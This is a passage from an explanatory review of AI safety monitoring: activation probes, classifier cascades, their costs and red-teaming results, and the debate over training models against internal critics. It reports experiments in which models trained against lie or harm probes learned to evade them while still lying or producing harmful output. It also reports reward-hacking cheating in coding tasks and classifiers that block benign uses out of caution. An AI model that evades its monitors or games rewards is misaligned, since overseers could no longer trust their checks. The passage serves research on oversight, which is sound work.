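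*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) proposes adding a 29-token instruction after the user's message, telling the target model to classify the message as malicious or benign, then training a probe on the activation at the end of the instruction. This takes less compute than Tillman and Mossing's similar method, which required the model to process the passage a second time. The model branches off from the attention data it has already stored for the message, so it processes only the 29 new tokens.

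The instruction adds about 3% to the compute needed to read a 1,000-token message, and it consistently improved detection. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the classification format, since it appeared even when the instruction named no real criterion. Naming the real classes mattered more at low false positive rates. Very specific criteria worked less well on new kinds of text. The method suits a single check on each request, because repeating it after every token of the reply would multiply the compute by about 30.

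### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade uses a cheap critic on everything and a more expensive one only where it is needed. If the first critic costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $r$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2.$$

In a cascade, the first critic can raise many more false alarms than would otherwise be acceptable, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But the cascade misses any harmful exchange that the first critic doesn't escalate. If the first critic escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

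Anthropic studied this arrangement in 2025, in the work that introduced the moving-average rule. With its largest classifier as the second stage, the two first stages that worked best were both cheap: a probe with a moving average, and a copy of the model with a single retrained layer. Either one cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance, although the published costs are only illustrative because publishing the real ones would reveal commercial details.

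*Constitutional Classifiers++* first describes a cascade of two text classifiers, both of which judge the reply in the context of the request (exchange classifiers). The first costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier's cost, $c_2$, is 1, the average cost is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, mostly from screening harmless exchanges.

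A probe needs almost no compute as the first stage. In the final system it also escalates less traffic, about 5.5%, so total compute falls to 0.055, about an eighth of the previous figure. This matches the saving Anthropic reports.

### Why the probe also helps the final verdict

For escalated exchanges, the final system combines the logits of both critics:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

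Suppose the threshold is zero. If the probe's logit is +2 and the classifier's is −3, the result is −0.25 and the reply continues. If the probe's logit is +4 and the classifier's is still −3, the result is +0.85 and the system stops the reply, although the classifier alone would have allowed it.

Like any ensemble, this one depends on its members making different mistakes. On the red-teaming data, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku 4.5 classifier's was lower than that between the two text classifiers' scores. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also gave a lower attack success rate than combining the two text classifiers, and the text-classifier pair was only modestly better than either classifier alone. The team chose each pair's weights on the test data, so the results are somewhat optimistic, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the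 Haiku classifier.

This doesn't prove that the activations contain information that the text lacks. The two text classifiers are both fine-tuned language models that read the same words, so they would probably make similar mistakes. The probe reads activations, but it also has a different form and depends on a different model. The team could have separated these explanations by adding a probe on the activations of another model that reads the same exchange.

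Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, adds that a user can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal states. The published tests don't test this claim separately. Kramár and colleagues are less optimistic about their own probes. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

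### Results on real traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its verdicts without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. At a million exchanges a day, the system would escalate about 55,000 and refuse 500. The table compares the four systems in the paper. A serious failure is a method that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

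| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Serious failures found by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. An updated classifier and a more efficient pipeline had already cut compute by a factor of three, so part of the reduction doesn't come from cascades or probes. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with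 23.7% for its first published system.

Accounts of *Constitutional Classifiers++* can differ because its abstract exists in two versions. The version in the preprint and the conference proceedings gives the 40-fold saving and the 0.05% refusal rate. The version on the conference's poster page gives a 5.4-fold saving and a 0.036% refusal rate, which are the figures for the cascade without a probe.

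The system with the probe refused 0.05% of queries, which is a good rate, though the cascade of two text classifiers refused fewer. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it published for its first system. But its later implementation of that older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the probe.

The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the ranking suggests. One failure in 198,000 queries is 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of the four, but with a single failure the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the other systems. The target models, rewards and some of the questions also changed between tests. Still, a system costing a small fraction as much had only one serious failure in an estimated 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

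### Letting the probe decide the clear cases

Anthropic's probe can pass an exchange or escalate it, but cannot stop a reply by itself. Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds. The probe passes texts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model.

Such a cascade can be more accurate than either critic alone. Suppose the probe is confident about 92% of texts and wrong on 1% of them, but wrong on 20% of the rest. Its total error is 2.5%. A language model that is wrong on 2% of both groups has an error of 2%. If the language model judges only the 8% that the probe is unsure about, the total error falls to $0.92 \times 1\% + 0.08 \times 2\% = 1.1\%$. The cascade beats the language model only because the probe is more accurate on the texts it is confident about.

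To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending all the validation texts to the language model. They then let the probe take over from both ends of its ranking, passing the $k_L$ texts with the lowest scores and flagging the $k_R$ texts with the highest. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on text $i$ under each decision, the change in total loss is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{lowest } k_L} \big(\ell_i^{\text{pass}} - \ell_i^{\text{LLM}}\big) + \sum_{i \in \text{highest } k_R} \big(\ell_i^{\text{flag}} - \ell_i^{\text{LLM}}\big).$$

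The two sums don't affect each other, so the search can always cut the next call from whichever end adds less error per call. Sometimes the added error is negative, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. An operator with a fixed budget may need to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. The pair with the lowest error requires no random choice, so the same text always gets the same verdict.

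The best cascade tested combines the rolling-attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either critic alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every case. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead gave worse results at every budget, even though the comparison favored Pro by leaving out the cost of its reasoning tokens.

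An appendix lists the deferred share at the same point as about 3% instead of 8%. Both shares are too large for a fiftieth of the cost unless the deferred texts were shorter than average, which is possible because the test set includes prompts of nearly a million tokens. The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. They also rest on an approximation that treats the cascade's error as a weighted average of the two critics' errors, and such an average can never be lower than both. The evidence for a large saving is therefore much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

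### Keeping a probe working

Training a probe on every layer makes storage a problem. In a model with Gemma 3 27B's dimensions, one token's activations from all 62 layers take up about 0.67 megabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 11 kilobytes for one layer. Anthropic's team found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to save and reload them, and could train several versions of a probe on each fresh batch. Kramár and colleagues, who used one layer, recommend storing activations on disk instead so that new designs are quick to test.

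A server also doesn't run a model exactly as the model ran during the probe's training. It groups requests into batches of varying size and may use a different numerical precision, both of which change the rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes of three designs under such changes. On prompts, the differences were small and harmless. During generation, rounding can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs. The probe's score also changes, largely because the probe is scoring different text.

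Updates to the target model are a more serious concern, since they can move the directions that a probe reads. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, most earlier studies tested monitors only on the model they were built for, and none had systematically checked frozen probes after routine updates. A developer who updates a model often should therefore budget for testing its probes, and probably for retraining them. Bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can also make a good classifier useless, according to Anthropic's team, which recommends testing the whole system end to end.

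Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also using probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag cyber misuse in real time, and that the company could block traffic it identified as malicious. Cyber Security News reported that there were six new cybersecurity probes and that they measure activations while the model writes its response.

False alarms remain a problem in this field, where legitimate and harmful requests look alike. In its September 2026 account of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says its classifiers (a term that can cover text classifiers as well as probes) will continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more easily triggered than Claude Opus 5's.

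## What changes when a critic's score is used to train the model it reads?

When a critic monitors a model whose weights stay fixed, its error rates on realistic test data are a reasonable guide to its error rates in use. They stop being a reasonable guide once a developer trains the model on the critic's score, because training favours any change that improves the score, whether or not it improves the behaviour. If a deception probe misses 10% of a fixed model's lies in tests, it will probably miss about 10% in use. If the developer then trains the model to lower the probe's score, the lies that remain may be mostly of the kind the probe misses.

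Models trained against a critic can learn to evade its detection while keeping the behaviour that training was supposed to remove. This has happened in some experiments, but others have produced models that are more honest or less harmful. The result depends on how the score enters training, how accurate the critic is, and how far the model can move from its starting point.

### Reward, penalty or label

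In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - \bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $R(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\bar R$ is the average. Suppose a deception probe gives two answers scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and the reward is one minus the score. The rewards are 0.1 and 0.8, so the first answer gets a weight of −0.35 and the second +0.35. The critic contributes only these numbers. The update contains no term that lowers the score of an unchanged answer by altering its activations, as Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, although activations can still shift as a side effect.

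A developer can train against the probe more directly with a differentiable penalty, adding $\lambda p$ to the training loss, where $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is the probe's score for activation $h$. The penalty's gradient with respect to $h$ is $\lambda p(1-p)\,w$, so every update pushes the activation in the direction opposite to $w$, whether or not the model's answer changes.

The third option is to use the critic to label data by comparing finished answers. The developer then trains the model on the preferred answers, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Because the developer usually collects the answers in advance, the model has little opportunity to find answers that the critic misjudges.

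Many of these methods also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes as a reward to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions that call for long factual answers. One attention probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The model must then maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes, using web search to check the claims.

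The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, "not the student's activations", as Goodfire puts it. The same text therefore always gets the same score, and the model can raise its score only by writing something different. But the probes can't detect anything that exists only in the trained model's activations. If Cooney and colleagues' gender models denied knowing a user's gender, a frozen copy of the original model would process the denial just as it would an honest one.

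The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of this did not come from the model making fewer false claims on its own:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve existing false claims | 13 |

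The last two parts require the probes at run time, and the system picks the best of 32 sampled corrections. With the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% without any training. The 10-point improvement is still useful. The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from claiming less.

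Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

After training, the reward probes chose corrections about equally well whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and the same Gemini grader both labelled the probes' training data and judged the results. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might make it easier for the model to evade the probes.

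### When a lie detector produces honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a linear probe to help label preference data. Each of their 65,000 examples contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained the probe on 5% of the examples and used it to check the rest for lies.

Their simulated labellers prefer a lie unless the probe detects it. An undetected lie has a value of 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. The probability of preferring a lie with value $R_d$ to the truth is

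$$\frac{e^{R_d}}{e^{R_d} + e^{1}},$$

which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one (the paper gives 5% for the latter, which doesn't match its formula). If the probe catches 70% of lies, the labellers choose the lie in $0.3 \times 73\% + 0.7 \times 12\%$, or about 30%, of pairs.

Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The other method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. Models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time when the probe caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. The labels still favoured honesty overall, so these models must have learned which lies would earn a high reward.

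With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, the deception rate was about 90% under a weak KL penalty and approached zero under a strong one. The strength of the penalty mattered much less with a probe that caught about 90% of lies.

The probe in this study also read the original model's activations, so reading a frozen copy is not enough to produce honesty. One important difference from Goodfire's experiment is that an undetected lie earned more reward than the truth here, whereas Goodfire's model could earn a good reward by withdrawing a claim. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 review of this research, similarly argues that training is safer when honest ways to earn a high reward are easy to find. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in model, task and training method.

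Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of the relevant lies, choosing training methods that explore little, regularising strongly towards an honest model, and checking the result with separate monitors. They tested on only one dataset, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for the largest reasoning models. Taufeeque and colleagues later found both honest and evasive outcomes in a more realistic coding task. According to the review, stronger KL and probe penalties made honest outcomes more likely in all four of their models, without reducing the share of tests passed.

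### Training against toxicity

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared using a probe's scores as preference labels and as a penalty when training Gemma-3-1B. To make the labels, which they used for DPO, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and a linear probe picked the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. For the penalty, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

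They then measured two kinds of probe. Held-out probes were fitted to separate data and were not used to train the model. Retrained probes were fitted from scratch to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
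| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, with a one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| The same, with a ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The labels reduced toxicity, but the penalty only slightly limited the increase caused by the toxic training data. The results come from one run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. The retrained probes' high AUCs are some evidence that toxicity remained detectable.

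Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe labels preserves detection because the model needs the features that distinguish preferred from rejected replies. They did not test this explanation, and its weakness is that the DPO loss contains only the two replies, whether a probe or a text classifier chose them, so the model never receives the probe's activations or scores.

### Updating the probe during training

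A stronger test of penalties came in September 2026. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that continue to learn as the model changes. Its penalty for $K$ linear or non-linear probes is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\, 1 + z_k(h_t)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer tokens and $z_k(h_t)$ is the score of probe $k$ at token $t$. A score of +2 costs 3, a score of −0.5 costs 0.5, and any score of −1 or below costs nothing. The loss also includes a KL penalty on ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's other abilities.

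The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially while general abilities stayed close to their original level.

On Qwen3-14B, updated probes raised the honesty score on 100 MASK prompts from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with sixteen non-linear probes and 0.75 with sixteen linear probes. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the point in each training run with the best MASK score.

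A lower harmfulness score did not always mean a good answer. The trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". Many other answers, particularly Mistral's, were garbled. The probes penalised harmful activations but did not specify a good reply. In the honesty experiments, the model did not have this problem and often challenged false premises instead.

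New linear probes still detected harmfulness and dishonesty after training. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The main test used existing labelled texts, so it shows that the trained models still represent harm or deception in those texts. A more demanding test would use the trained models' own remaining lies and harmful answers.

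### Which critics and safeguards hold up?

More expressive critics have not consistently done better or worse than simpler ones when used in training. Prasad and colleagues argue that simple probes leave a model fewer ways to earn a high reward for bad behaviour, but they did not compare probes of different sizes. In the September study, training against sixteen non-linear probes reduced harmfulness more than training against one linear probe, although both had detected harmfulness about equally well beforehand. Sixteen linear probes did best for honesty. Cundy and Gleave also tried a detector based on sparse autoencoder features, but it was less accurate than the ordinary probe.

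How a probe pools across tokens may matter more. According to the 2026 review, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that escaped detection and found that probes scoring individual tokens were vulnerable, while attention probes and probes with max pooling remained robust. They gave no reward for harmless answers, so the pressure to evade the probes was unusually strong. About 30% of the evasion persisted when the original and trained models processed identical text. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model would remove that portion, but not the evasion that comes from changes in the text.

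The evidence on ensembles of probes is mixed. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, but penalising all ten reduced toxicity no more than penalising one. Using sixteen probes did help in the September study, where the model had to satisfy all of them at once, whereas Wehner and Fritz used theirs in turn.

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) proposes training with a larger critic, a reward model of about 46 million parameters that reads a model's attention patterns. It argues that different internal reasoning can produce the same text, which an ordinary reward model would score identically. But an internal critic may be unnecessary when the output already reveals the fault. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that the cheating that emerges in tasks with verifiable rewards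 is often obvious, and that hidden cheating, which would require a probe to detect, almost never appears.

A held-out critic, one not used in training, is useful only if it remains accurate while the developer trains the model against another critic. Aether Research tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. In a coding task that rewarded cheating, training against a probe sometimes weakened language-model monitors, and training against a weak language-model monitor sometimes weakened probes. The samples were small and the error bars wide, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Sometimes the held-out critic needs only a new threshold, because its scores for cheating fall but stay above those for honest work.

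### Should internal critics stay out of training?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz popularised the name "the most forbidden technique" for training against interpretability tools. The main argument against doing so is that developers need an independent test of the model. If they train only on its outputs, they can still look for deception in its activations. If they train on the activations too and the probe stops detecting deception, the model may have become honest or the probe may have stopped working, and developers may have no deeper evidence to tell which. Supporters of this view also worry that AI companies will adopt a useful technique unless someone proves that it causes harm.

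By contrast, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends research on using model internals in training in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons, may also be easier to specify internally. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes or activation oracles may still work, though he notes that nobody yet knows.

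Nanda was more worried about updating a probe during training than about using a frozen one, because repeated updates might teach the model to represent the property in a way that no probe can read. In the September experiments, frozen probes failed to change the behaviour and updated probes left the property readable, which is the opposite pattern. His concern could still apply to longer training or larger models.

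An intermediate position is to train on some internal critics and reserve others for testing. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* supports this if the reserved critics are not closely related to the ones used in training. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* is stricter. It says developers should first have a reason to expect the features they read to withstand optimisation better than the misbehaviour does, and that they almost certainly don't have one.

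An internal critic can lose accuracy even if its score is never used in training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' coding task, general deception probes fell from an AUC of about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 without any probe penalty, and adding the penalty did not increase the underlying shift in activations. A new probe trained on that task still detected the cheating perfectly. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning changed a safety probe's AUC by at most 0.002, but the models had barely changed.
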